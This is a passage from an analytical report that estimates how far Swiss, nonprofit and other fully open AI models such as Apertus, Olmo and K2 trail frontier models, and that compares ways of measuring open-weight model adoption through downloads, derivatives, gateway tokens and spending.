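Federico Magnolfi estimates in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus 1.0 was around two years behind the best American models at launch. Magnolfi leads language processing at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds AI systems. His estimate is one engineer's judgement, and Swissinfo does not describe how he reached it. Artificialy uses Apertus in its work for clients, so he has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

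His estimate also puts an upper limit on Olmo's lag. Olmo 3.1 scored higher than Apertus on the same version of the index, so closed models cannot have reached Olmo's level before they reached Apertus's. If they reached Apertus's level around September 2023, then Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, was at most 27 months behind. The true lag is probably much shorter, because Olmo 3.1 scored 59% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Apertus scored about 30%. Experts with doctorates score 65%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%.

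*K2-V2* (2025), the technical report from the model's maker, IFM, places it above Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, and just below Qwen3-235B, from April 2025. K2-V2 came out in December 2025, so it was between 7 and 15 months behind Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, and a talk by Artificial Analysis, summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, puts the usual lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at three to nine months. Adding the two lags puts K2-V2 ten months to two years behind the frontier. The upper half of that range is more likely, since IFM chose which tests to report.

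K2 Horizon's lag takes more arithmetic, because Artificial Analysis scored it only on recent versions of the index, which few older closed models have sat. However, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* reports its results on every test in version 4.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights: 34% for agent tasks, 24% for coding, 24% for science and 18% for general knowledge and reading. Assuming that the tests in each of the first three categories count equally, the score is

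0.34 × 40.5 + 0.24 × 56.5 + 0.24 × 42.6 + 0.18 × 52.2 ≈ 47

The same calculation gives 51 for GLM-5.2, matching the score Artificial Analysis published in June, so the assumption seems safe. GPT-5.4 also scored about 51 on version 4.1, and OpenAI released it in March 2026, six months before K2 Horizon. The lag is therefore at least six months, and longer if an earlier closed model had already passed 47 or if IFM's own results overstate K2 Horizon's performance.

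### Why the newer indexes leave most of these models out

Each harder version of the index lowers the scores of the models already on it. Olmo 3.1 would have scored about 38 on version 3.0 if the ten tests counted equally. It scored 13.9 on version 4.0, and Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists 7.1 for what appears to be a later version. K2 Horizon's score fell faster. LLMBase's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists 37.8, apparently from the week the model was released. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists 31, and by late October the leaderboard listed 18. The top score stayed near 60 throughout because the big laboratories kept releasing better models.

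In January 2026, Artificial Analysis removed three tests in areas where Olmo was strongest: general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition programming. Olmo 3.1 solved 77% of the mathematics problems, against 97% for GPT-5.2. Among the remaining tests, it scored zero on one that requires operating a computer by typing commands, and zero on questions about long documents. Some of those documents run to 100,000 tokens, and Olmo can take in only 66,000 at once.

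Version 5.0 consists largely of long tasks of that sort. In one of the tests with the highest weight, a model works through simulated business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files and up to 500 steps per task. Recent small corporate models do very badly on this version. Mistral Small 4 scores 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B scores 2. Apertus would presumably score about as low, and a Swiss canton could not tell from a score of 1 or 2 whether the model can translate a letter.

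A blank means that Artificial Analysis has not scored the model on the current version, not that the model scored zero. It has scored only 83 models on that version, so OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B have blanks too. Artificial Analysis also notes that no public service offers Apertus 70B for testing, although Public AI and others have hosted it.

The blanks distort the general picture. Of the models in the table above, only K2 Horizon still has a current score. A chart of "open" models on the current index shows K2 Horizon alongside Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM but leaves out the models furthest behind, so the lag it shows is too short for Olmo or Apertus. Artificial Analysis' newer Progress Index is probably better for these models because it puts models released years apart on one scale, using the same family of methods as CAISI's.

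### Apertus on questions from Zurich residents

The most detailed evidence on Apertus in real use comes from Liip, a digital agency in Zurich. Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, an assistant that answers questions about city services. Its software finds relevant passages on the city's website, and a language model writes an answer from them. The main version uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In September 2025, Liip began running a second version with Apertus 70B. By June 2026, it had collected about 39,000 conversations with the main version and 3,400 with the Apertus version.

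| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, matched questions from users | 81% | 82% |
| Acceptable answers, 20 identical questions | 100% | 100% |
| Good answers | 72% | 55% |
| Faithfulness to the city's documents | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Both models usually give an adequate answer, but GPT-4o-mini gives a good one more often. It was better at following instructions and combining several sources, while Apertus tended to write too much. Apertus sometimes did better. When asked about the rules for the city's waste dump, GPT-4o-mini said it could not give specifics, while Apertus listed recycling centres and phone numbers and cited its sources. Liip graded Apertus's answer 6 out of 6 and GPT-4o-mini's 3.

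The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Liip acknowledges. Only the 20-question test gave both models the same questions at the same time, and 20 questions is a small sample. A model that gives acceptable answers 86% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting all 20 right. The other figures compare different users asking at different times, and the website and the hosting of Apertus changed over that period.

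The faithfulness score is meant to measure how far the city's documents support an answer, but Liip's metric also marks a model down for declining to answer, on the grounds that the model ignored available information. Part of the gap between 0.79 and 0.50 may therefore reflect how often Apertus declined rather than how often it made things up.

Liip reports that the share of good answers from Apertus rose from 59% in October 2025 to 63% in June 2026, but this rise is well within the noise, since GPT-4o-mini's monthly figure ranged from 63% to 83% over the same period. Liip is therefore too optimistic in concluding that the gap is narrowing.

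Even so, the result supports Magnolfi's estimate. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024 as a small, cheap model, well below the frontier at the time. Apertus came out nearly 14 months later and still gave fewer good answers than GPT-4o-mini. On this task, Apertus was therefore more than a year behind the frontier, and plausibly two years, though someone who needed only acceptable answers would not have noticed a lag.

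Apertus 1.5 is better than its predecessor, but it is unclear by how much. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that the new version gives more useful answers, follows instructions better and is more likely to decline when it lacks information. It still trails the commercial models on faithfulness, which Liip considers the most important criterion, and Liip has not used it in client projects. Some of the remaining errors may not come from the model itself. When Apertus gave a 2013 figure for Zurich's population, for example, the search software had failed to pick out the latest source. Artificialy sees clear progress in translation, reasoning and image understanding, but finds that Apertus 1.5 still falls short of other open-weight models at tasks that require it to act on its own over several steps. Neither company gave Swissinfo any figures for the new version.

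### Against corporate models of the same size

Comparing a 70-billion-parameter model with the frontier is a little unfair, since the frontier models are presumably much larger. A comparison with corporate open-weight models of the same size gives a better idea of what a public team could have achieved at the size it chose.

According to Swissinfo, the Apertus team's own benchmarks also put the original 70B model well behind open-weight models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip cites a score of 44% on an instruction-following test, compared with 58% for similar models. The model's size therefore explains only part of its lag.

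IFM's models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *K2 Think V2* estimates that model's score at 11 points, against a median of 8 for open-weight models with 40 to 150 billion parameters. K2 Horizon scored 31 when the median for larger open-weight models was 18. But beating the median is a modest achievement, because few people choose an average model when they can download the best one for free.

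How K2 Horizon compares with the better corporate models depends on who picks the tests. MiniMax-M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is similar in size, with 428 billion parameters to K2 Horizon's 375 billion, and both models use only 23 billion of them for each token. K2 Horizon is ahead on 10 of the 18 measures on IFM's model page, but on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, MiniMax-M3 scores 19 and K2 Horizon scores 18.

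IFM also advertises that K2 Horizon matches or beats open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size. The claim is fair for Inkling, the 975-billion-parameter model it refers to, which K2 Horizon beats on 13 of the 18 measures. It is not true of GLM-5.2, which is twice K2 Horizon's size, came out two and a half months earlier and is ahead on 14 of the 17 measures with results for both.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B is a much smaller model but an even stronger competitor. It has fewer parameters than Olmo 3.1 and can run on a single well-equipped computer. The software developer Simon Willison, in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, noted in August 2026 that it scored 52, the same as one of OpenAI's current closed models. K2 Horizon's calculated score was 47 on nearly the same version of the index. In late October, Qwen3.8 27B still led K2 Horizon, by 20 to 18.

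K2 Horizon needs roughly fourteen times as much memory as Qwen for a slightly lower score, which matters to anyone who wants to run a model on their own machines. K2 Horizon compares better when it runs on someone else's servers. It was the second-fastest model on the October leaderboard, at 681 tokens a second against 37 for Qwen, and its only listed provider was charging nothing for it.

Makers of fully open models often prefer to compare themselves with each other. The K2-V2 report calls its model the strongest fully open one. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told the Financial Times that K2 Think was "the most intelligent model at this level of openness" (*UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*). This comparison matters most to researchers who need to see the training data, because they can't use Qwen. It matters much less to most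 other users, who can choose freely between Qwen and K2 Horizon.

### Translation and smaller languages

The makers of public models would object that all these tests measure the wrong thing. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, is mostly in English. The Swiss team put about 40% of Apertus's training data into more than 1,800 other languages, including Romansh and Swiss German dialects, while Swissinfo cites estimates of around 10% for current AI models in general. Public models are most likely to match the frontier, if they can at all, in languages that companies have neglected.

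Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who developed Apertus, report that it rivals or surpasses open-weight models on multilingual benchmarks. The strongest support from outside the team comes from Artificialy, a company that found Apertus particularly good at translation and multilingual conversation in internal tests. Damiano Binaghi, who leads its deep learning work, says the company often prefers Apertus for clients' translations, "especially when they involve Switzerland's four national languages or sensitive documents". He adds that it does not do this out of charity.

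That sentence gives two reasons for choosing Apertus, and only one is about quality. The other is that a canton with sensitive documents needs a model that runs on machines it trusts, and Qwen would meet that need equally well. Testing whether Apertus translates better would require giving both models the same documents and having native speakers judge the results without knowing which model wrote which. The canton of Ticino's decision to translate with Apertus shows that the quality is good enough for its migration office, but it does not show that Apertus translates better than other models.

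AI Singapore's decision to build one version of SEA-LION on Apertus is even weaker evidence of Apertus's language skills. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that it chose Apertus for its openness, because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. He also said that being truly open restricts the data a maker can use and affects performance.

When a user asked in French whether the assistant spoke French, GPT-4o-mini replied fluently in French, but the version of Apertus that Liip tested said it could not answer questions about its own linguistic abilities. The problem was with following instructions rather than with French, and Liip saw better behaviour in later tests. Still, a Geneva resident who got that reply from a Swiss public service would probably not ask again.

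Independent multilingual tests cover few of the languages in question. Artificial Analysis has a multilingual index of 16 languages, which includes German, French and Italian but not Romansh, and Indonesian and Burmese but not Thai or Vietnamese. Each language gets about 400 multiple-choice questions, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the test can only distinguish models whose scores are quite far apart. The questions also test knowledge, so a model's score may not reflect how well it writes Burmese or translates a residence permit.

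The claim that public models lead in neglected languages is plausible for Apertus in Switzerland, and people who use it for that work rate it highly. But nearly all the evidence comes from its makers and a company that builds services on it, and no comparison with the best closed models on the same documents supports the claim. Companies' models also improve in these languages as they get better overall, even without a particular effort, so any lead Apertus had in September 2025 may have shrunk.

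## How usage is counted, and how much goes to open-weight models

By late summer 2026, open-weight models were processing most of the tokens on OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway, two services that give developers access to many companies' models. Open-weight models' share of all the tokens that AI models process is much smaller, probably between 4% and 15%, because people who don't use these services mostly use closed models. Every other way of counting usage also leaves some out, and which company seems to be ahead depends on what is left out.

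### Downloads

Most download figures come from Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand count every request to the site for a model's files as a download, so a company whose automatic tests fetch a fresh copy each time may add hundreds a day. The count excludes people who use a model through a cloud provider that keeps its own copy, and people who get it from ModelScope, a similar Chinese site.

Download counts favour small models, which are used in many automatic tests. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand track. In late May 2026, the most downloaded model on their lists was Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that can read images, with 206.8 million downloads. DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded of the very large models, had 24.8 million.

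Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal logs to correct for some of this by counting at most one download per user per day. Suppose a firm's test system fetches model A 300 times a day for 30 days, while 1,000 people download model B once each. The raw counts are 9,000 for A and 1,000 for B, but the corrected counts are 30 and 1,000. The researchers also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which removed more than half the models on the site but only 2.4% of the downloads.

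Their other main correction is to count a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. Old software keeps downloading old models long after people have stopped using them. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads a tiny model called OPT-125M to test itself. Longpre and colleagues argue that a better or cheaper version usually appears within a year, so the excluded downloads are mostly not real use. The rule seems too harsh on some models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came out in July 2024 and was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026, but none of its downloads after July 2025 would count.

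Download counts also depend on who gets credit for an adapted model. If a user downloads a compressed copy of Qwen from lmstudio-community, the download could count for lmstudio-community or for Alibaba, Qwen's developer. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid. They credit the base model's developer in their charts of trends over time but not in their ranking of developers, which is why a repackager ranks first. For a study of AI values, crediting the base model makes more sense unless the adapter has retrained it to behave differently.

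Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, unaffiliated individuals had 33.8% of the corrected downloads, international or online groups 23.8%, Chinese developers 17.1% and American developers 15.8%. These figures are a poor guide to who makes the chatbots people use, because they cover every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image generators and speech recognition models, and text generation made up only about a fifth of downloads in 2025.

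Lambert and Brand solve that problem by choosing the models first. Their list has about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It leaves out image generators and models that only turn text into numbers for search engines. For the period before July 2025, they also filtered out sudden spikes in the daily counts. They assign each model to a region by where its maker is headquartered.

| Makers' headquarters | Cumulative downloads, March 2025 | Cumulative downloads, March 2026 |
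|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

China overtook the United States in late July 2025. Europe had led in the months after ChatGPT's release thanks to the French company Mistral, and the United States had led after Meta released Llama 3. "Europe" here means only Mistral and Hugging Face.

China's lead depends on one company's models, Qwen, which account for 942 million of the country's 1.15 billion downloads. Without them, China would have about 208 million, far fewer than the United States. Much of Qwen's total comes from small models, whose download counts are the least reliable.

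The two studies put Qwen and DeepSeek in opposite orders. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen had 325 million downloads by September 2025, while DeepSeek had 128 million by January 2026. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking, DeepSeek's account had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen's had 4.6%. The periods differ, and the ranking credits repackaged copies of Qwen to the accounts that repackaged them. The limit of one download per user per day probably also explains part of the difference, because it most reduces the counts for small models that automated systems download repeatedly.

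A company's own count can be even further off. In July 2026, Google's chief executive said that people had downloaded its open-weight Gemma models more than 900 million times, including 300 million downloads of Gemma 4, which came out in April (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). That leaves 600 million for the older versions. In Lambert and Brand's March data, all American makers other than Meta had fewer than 250 million downloads combined. Older Gemma models are unlikely to have gained 350 million downloads in four months, so Google is presumably also counting downloads from other sites or of other people's adaptations.

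### Derivatives and the Relative Adoption Metric

Developers who adapt a model and publish the result on Hugging Face usually name the original in a tag. Counting these tags shows which models other people build on. Lambert and Brand count an adapted model only if it has more than five downloads, and they leave out copies that were only converted to run on a personal computer.

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. Chinese makers together had 70% in February 2026, so DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and the other Chinese makers besides Qwen's had about one percentage point between them.

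A derivative with six downloads counts as much as one with a million, and models that companies adapt privately aren't counted. Spam also distorts the count, and Lambert and Brand blame it for a spike in June 2024. Still, counting derivatives may be the most useful Hugging Face measure for the question of values, because it shows whose trained models independent developers start from. Most of them now start from Alibaba's.

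Lambert and Brand also wanted to compare models of different sizes and ages, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) compares each model with others of its size at the same age:

RAM = D / C₁₀

D is the number of times a model has been downloaded a given number of days after its release. C₁₀ is the number for the tenth most downloaded model in the same size class at the same age. The tenth model is the reference point because one extremely popular model can raise a class's average to about ten times its median.

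Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads a week after release, compared with 24,000 for the tenth-placed model of its size at the same point, so its RAM was about 7. After 60 days it had 6.3 million, compared with 1.5 million, and its RAM was about 4. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B had a RAM of 20 after 180 days, which is far better than its raw download total suggests.

RAM measures how quickly people adopt a model after its release, and it can be a poor guide to later adoption. DeepSeek V3.2's RAM score stayed below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked its launch, but by May 2026 the model was the fourth most downloaded in the largest size class, with 16 million downloads.

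### Tokens through gateways

Token counts are better evidence of use than downloads, because people can download a model without running it. OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account, and its *LLM Rankings* orders the models by the number of tokens they process this way.

The OpenRouter figures in Lambert and Brand cover only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so closed models are not in the total. Among those ten, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model was in the top ten, though some people were probably still using Llama. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025 and had a 27.2% share the next month.

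Open-weight models came to account for most of OpenRouter's total traffic during 2026. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, found that Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of usage in March to more than half by the summer. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, and that six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion of them, or 53%. The Chinese and open-weight categories overlap heavily but not completely, since some Chinese companies keep models closed and the open-weight GPT-OSS is American.

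OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group, and their usage is changing fast. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports 790 trillion tokens for October, nearly 25 times January's total. Accounts that OpenRouter classes as agents accounted for 76% of them, up from 8% a year earlier. An agent working on a program may reread the same files at every step, so it can use a very large number of tokens on a task even if only one person looks briefly at the result.

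Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and apps, runs a similar gateway for the teams that build them. Its published monthly figures for 2026 show use of open-weight models growing quickly.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | – |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and those for April and July from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figure comes from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The highest single-day share was 62%, on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

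For June and July, Vercel counted tokens as open-weight only if they came from the four companies that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It did not count tokens from Qwen or GPT-OSS running on someone else's servers as open-weight, so the true open-weight shares were somewhat higher.

Individual companies' shares can change sharply within months. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April and a quarter in July, while Google fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Vercel points out that customers can change models by editing one line of code. Easy switching is a reason to use a gateway, so gateways attract customers who like to switch between models. A company that has settled on one supplier has less need for a gateway and may well buy direct.

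### Spending, surveys and counts of users

Spending gives a very different answer from tokens. In June, open-weight models had 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway and about 4% of the spending, so the price of an open-weight token relative to any other token was

(4 ÷ 29) ÷ (96 ÷ 71) ≈ 0.10

or about a tenth. Companies send cheap models the bulky work and keep the expensive ones for tasks where mistakes cost money. Anthropic alone took 61% of June's spending, and at least 72% in coding agents, back-office agents and app generation.

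The July figures suggest that this division is weakening. Open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled, and nearly all of the increase came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Customers had previously spent little on open-weight models.

Low prices also inflate token counts. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares a week in January with one in November and finds that spending rose only 7.6-fold while the price per token fell by 83%. So a model can gain a large share of tokens by becoming cheap enough to use carelessly.

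Spending is also an imperfect measure of use. Vercel values every request at the published list price, even if the customer has negotiated a discount. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers, which only open-weight models allow, pays for chips and electricity but nothing to the model's maker, so figures for spending on AI providers leave out this use.

Surveys can in principle reach people who never use a gateway, but they count users, not how much each one uses. A firm that tried Qwen once may give the same answer as a firm that runs its whole call centre on it. Many respondents also won't know which model they use, because apps need not tell them. A gateway can count firms more accurately because it records which models they run. Vercel found that roughly one in eight of its enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June. Open-weight models accounted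 for 29% of the tokens that month, which suggests that a fairly small number of customers use them heavily, although the two figures use different definitions and the second also covers smaller customers.

Big consumer assistants look much more important in user counts than in gateway data. Google's Gemini app, which people can use without a gateway, had 950 million monthly users in July, according to Pichai, and passed 1 billion by October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

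### Do the measures agree?

Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because OpenRouter offers a limited selection of models to a limited set of users, and its figures favour models that people cannot reach through an API (a connection for other software) elsewhere. For example, a developer who wants Claude can go to Anthropic, but OpenRouter may be the easiest way to try a new model from a small laboratory. They consider Hugging Face downloads, once corrected, by far the most reliable measure. Several of them work for Hugging Face, so they are not neutral, but their objections to OpenRouter are sound and also apply to Vercel's gateway.

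Lambert and Brand, who use both sources, do not answer these objections directly. They say that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends and a similar distribution. They are right about trends between countries. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads and took a large lead on OpenRouter around the same time, in summer 2025, and most new derivatives are now based on Chinese models too.

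The claim that the measures show "a similar distribution" is hard to accept for individual companies. Qwen dominates downloads and derivatives, but DeepSeek led OpenRouter's open-weight tokens in January 2026 with 31.1%, and Xiaomi came close behind with hardly any downloads. Meta was second in downloads and absent from OpenRouter's top ten. Lambert and Brand explain part of this: Alibaba publishes models in every size, and people download the small ones, while DeepSeek's few large models handle more of the traffic on gateways. The split between companies matters most here because companies, not countries, do the post-training.

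Even if downloads and gateway tokens agreed, that would not prove much, since both mainly record what developers do. Lambert has since become more cautious. In November 2026, he called all measurements of open model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026). He now relies mainly on OpenRouter's open-weight share and on how well Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI are doing, three startups that run open-weight models for customers. The large cloud companies probably host a lot of open-weight use too, but he has not seen them break their usage down by type of model.

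### An estimate for all tokens

Neither gateway's data includes usage of the ChatGPT or Gemini apps, the AI answers in Google Search, or usage under contracts that companies sign directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's published figures give a rough idea of how much this leaves out.

In May 2026, Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported that the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month. Its APIs for outside developers handled about 19 billion tokens a minute. Over a 31-day month, that comes to about 850 trillion tokens, or 27% of the total. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products.

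By October Google's APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, Rijo reports, or about 1,430 trillion a month. That was nearly twice OpenRouter's October total of 790 trillion. If the APIs still made up 27% of all the tokens Google processed, the company's total was around 5,400 trillion.

If 60% of OpenRouter's October tokens went to open-weight models, those models handled 474 trillion tokens. The 60% is a guess, set a little above the Chinese models' share to allow for models from other countries. The open-weight share of all tokens depends on what other usage one counts.

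| What is counted, October 2026 | Open-weight tokens (trillions) | All tokens (trillions) | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter and Google's APIs | 474 | 2,220 | 21% |
| OpenRouter and everything at Google | 474 | 6,190 | 8% |
| The same, if other closed providers together match Google | 474 | 11,590 | 4% |
| The same, plus three times as much open-weight use outside OpenRouter as on it | 1,896 | 13,012 | 15% |

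The last two rows are the most realistic and give the range of 4% to 15%. The calculation counts some tokens twice, because OpenRouter passes requests for Gemini on to Google, but this makes little difference to the result.

The last assumption is the weakest, because "three times as much" is only a guess at the total. Open-weight models also run on DeepSeek's own service, on Chinese clouds, on the hosting startups' servers and on private machines. Only a very large error would change the overall picture, though. If Google were the only closed provider outside OpenRouter, open-weight models would need about 5,700 trillion tokens a month to reach half of the total, 12 times what they had on OpenRouter. If other closed providers together matched Google, open-weight models would need 23 times what they had on OpenRouter. The estimate is most likely to be too low for China, because it includes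 no separate figure for Chinese consumer apps.

The OpenRouter and Google figures have to come from the same month because OpenRouter is growing so fast. Comparing its October volume with Google's May total would give 12% instead of the 8% in the table. In January, OpenRouter's volume was about 32 trillion tokens, less than 5% of what Google's APIs were handling early in the year. By October it had reached 55%. Any such estimate goes out of date within months, and if the trend continues, the open-weight share will be higher next year.

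Tokens are also a poor measure of influence on people. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, about Google's 2025 total, argues that the figure mostly reflects computing effort and is a weak guide to real use. Tokens on OpenRouter have the same weakness, since three quarters of them come from agents. The value environment should be weighted by something closer to the number of answers that people read. On that measure, the assistants with hundreds of millions of users probably count for more than their tokens suggest, and open-weight models for less.

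Some evidence points the other way. On Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek's share of the tokens used by personal assistants more than tripled in July, while Google's fell by more than half. Other companies built those assistants, and their users may never learn that DeepSeek's model is writing the replies.

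## How much use nonprofit, national and community models get

Nonprofit, national and community models get very little use by global standards. Olmo and Apertus together have about 1% of the downloads of the leading open-weight language models. The main public service for chatting with Apertus has thousands of users a day, while Google's Gemini app has more than a billion a month. A few government offices, newsrooms and laboratories regularly use some of these models, but download counts barely reflect this.

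### Downloads and derivatives

Apertus passed four million downloads on Hugging Face in its first year, Swissinfo reports. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss engineering academy SATW, reports more than two million in the first few months, so interest was probably strongest early on. Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivatives.

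The table compares Apertus with other projects. The counts for Qwen, Ai2 and Pythia come from Lambert and Brand, the SEA-LION count from Malay Mail (2025), and the EuroLLM count from the model's Hugging Face page, *EuroLLM 22B*.

| Project | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942.1 million | to March 2026 |
| Ai2 (Olmo) | 14.8 million | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Pythia, smallest popular version | 13.4 million | to May 2026 |
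| Apertus | over 4 million | September 2025 to September 2026 |
| SEA-LION | about 235,000 | to May 2025 |
| EuroLLM-22B, base version | 2,517 | one month, about September 2026 |

Ai2 does well for a charity, with more downloads than IBM (8.6 million) over the same eight months and about half as many as Nvidia (30.7 million). Ai2 (2026) gives a much larger figure, more than 50 million since spring 2024, but this is a poor guide to how much Olmo is used, because it includes datasets and Ai2 also makes models for robots and satellite images. Ai2 also publishes versions saved partway through training, so one researcher studying how a model learns may download many copies.

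The Pythia figure covers only the 160-million-parameter version, which is too small to hold a useful conversation. Researchers and automated tests probably account for most of its downloads.

The SEA-LION count is old. The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) still gave "more than 200,000" in June, presumably the same number, rounded. BLOOM is missing from the table because Lambert and Brand track only models released since ChatGPT, which came out a few months after BLOOM.

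Among newer national models, South Korea's have attracted the most attention. The South Korean government named five companies as national champions in 2025, and three Korean models were on Hugging Face's trending list at once in February 2026, according to Hugging Face (2026). But interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to the same report.

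### Compared with Qwen

Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026. At that rate it would match Apertus's first year in less than a day:

4 million ÷ (153.6 million ÷ 28 days) ≈ 0.73 days, or about 17½ hours

Lambert and Brand had counted 2.04 billion downloads in total by March 2026, and four million is 0.2% of that.

These comparisons are rough. The 2.04 billion total starts in November 2023, so the two periods overlap by only about six months, and it excludes Apertus. February was also an unusually good month for Qwen because Alibaba released Qwen3.5. At December's rate of 87.5 million, Qwen would have needed nearly a day and a half. Very small models also inflate Qwen's total, whereas Apertus came in only two fairly large sizes for most of the year.

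Comparing models of the same size removes that last problem but makes Apertus look worse. In April 2026, the 70-billion-parameter version had about 5,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had 21.6 million in the 22 months to May, or nearly a million a month, about 200 times as many. Unless the large Apertus was far more popular at launch, most of the four million downloads were of the 8-billion-parameter version.

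The gap has probably widened since. Fortune (2026) reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August, about 16 million a day. At that rate, Qwen would get as many downloads in six hours as Apertus got in its first year. The six-month total is more than three times what February's rate would give, so either Qwen's growth sped up sharply or the count is broader than Lambert and Brand's.

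The difference in derivatives is similar. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's August count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Apertus's total for the year is about half the number Qwen gains in a day.

A rough share for the nonprofit and national models comes from adding the monthly averages of Ai2 and Apertus, in millions, and dividing by the February downloads of Qwen and the next eight large makers:

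(14.8 ÷ 8 + 4 ÷ 12) ÷ (153.6 + 71.2) ≈ 2.2 ÷ 225 ≈ 1%

The true share is probably lower, because the eight makers do not seem to include Google, whose Gemma models are popular. Open-weight models process 4% to 15% of all tokens. If nonprofit and national models' share of open-weight tokens matched their share of downloads, they would process 0.04% to 0.15% of all tokens. That is close to the 0.1% assumed in the earlier example of the value environment.

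Apertus is still more popular than most models on Hugging Face, where about half have fewer than 200 downloads and the top 200 account for almost half of all downloads. Hugging Face also finds that models usually get the most use in the regions where they were made, which fits what little is known about who uses Apertus.

### Who the users are

The canton of Ticino is the best-documented user. Its employees translate between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. They may use online services such as DeepL, but must first anonymise documents by hand where necessary. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes an alternative that the canton's computer centre installed on its own machines, a version of the smaller Apertus model that the company Artificialy trained further on translations. About 100 employees were to test it first.

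In Artificialy's own tests, the smaller Apertus scored 90% before the extra training and 94% after, compared with 92% for the larger Apertus and 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. Only the smaller Apertus had the extra training, so these scores do not show that it was a better starting point than Llama.

Confidentiality does not fully explain the choice either, because Artificialy's tool previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral that could also have run on the canton's machines. Rudi Belotti of the computer centre gives a reason for choosing a public model that is unrelated to its ranking. He says that a public administration feels obliged to use ethical software, and that the canton can be sure Apertus learned only from data released for AI training.

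The Basel news outlet Bajour runs Apertus locally to prepare political news for its daily newsletter. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that Bajour's journalists also use it to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament and to look for politicians whose votes or actions contradict their earlier statements. Bajour offers these tools to other newsrooms. The remaining known users are mostly researchers. Medical researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building clinical models, and AI Singapore built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus.

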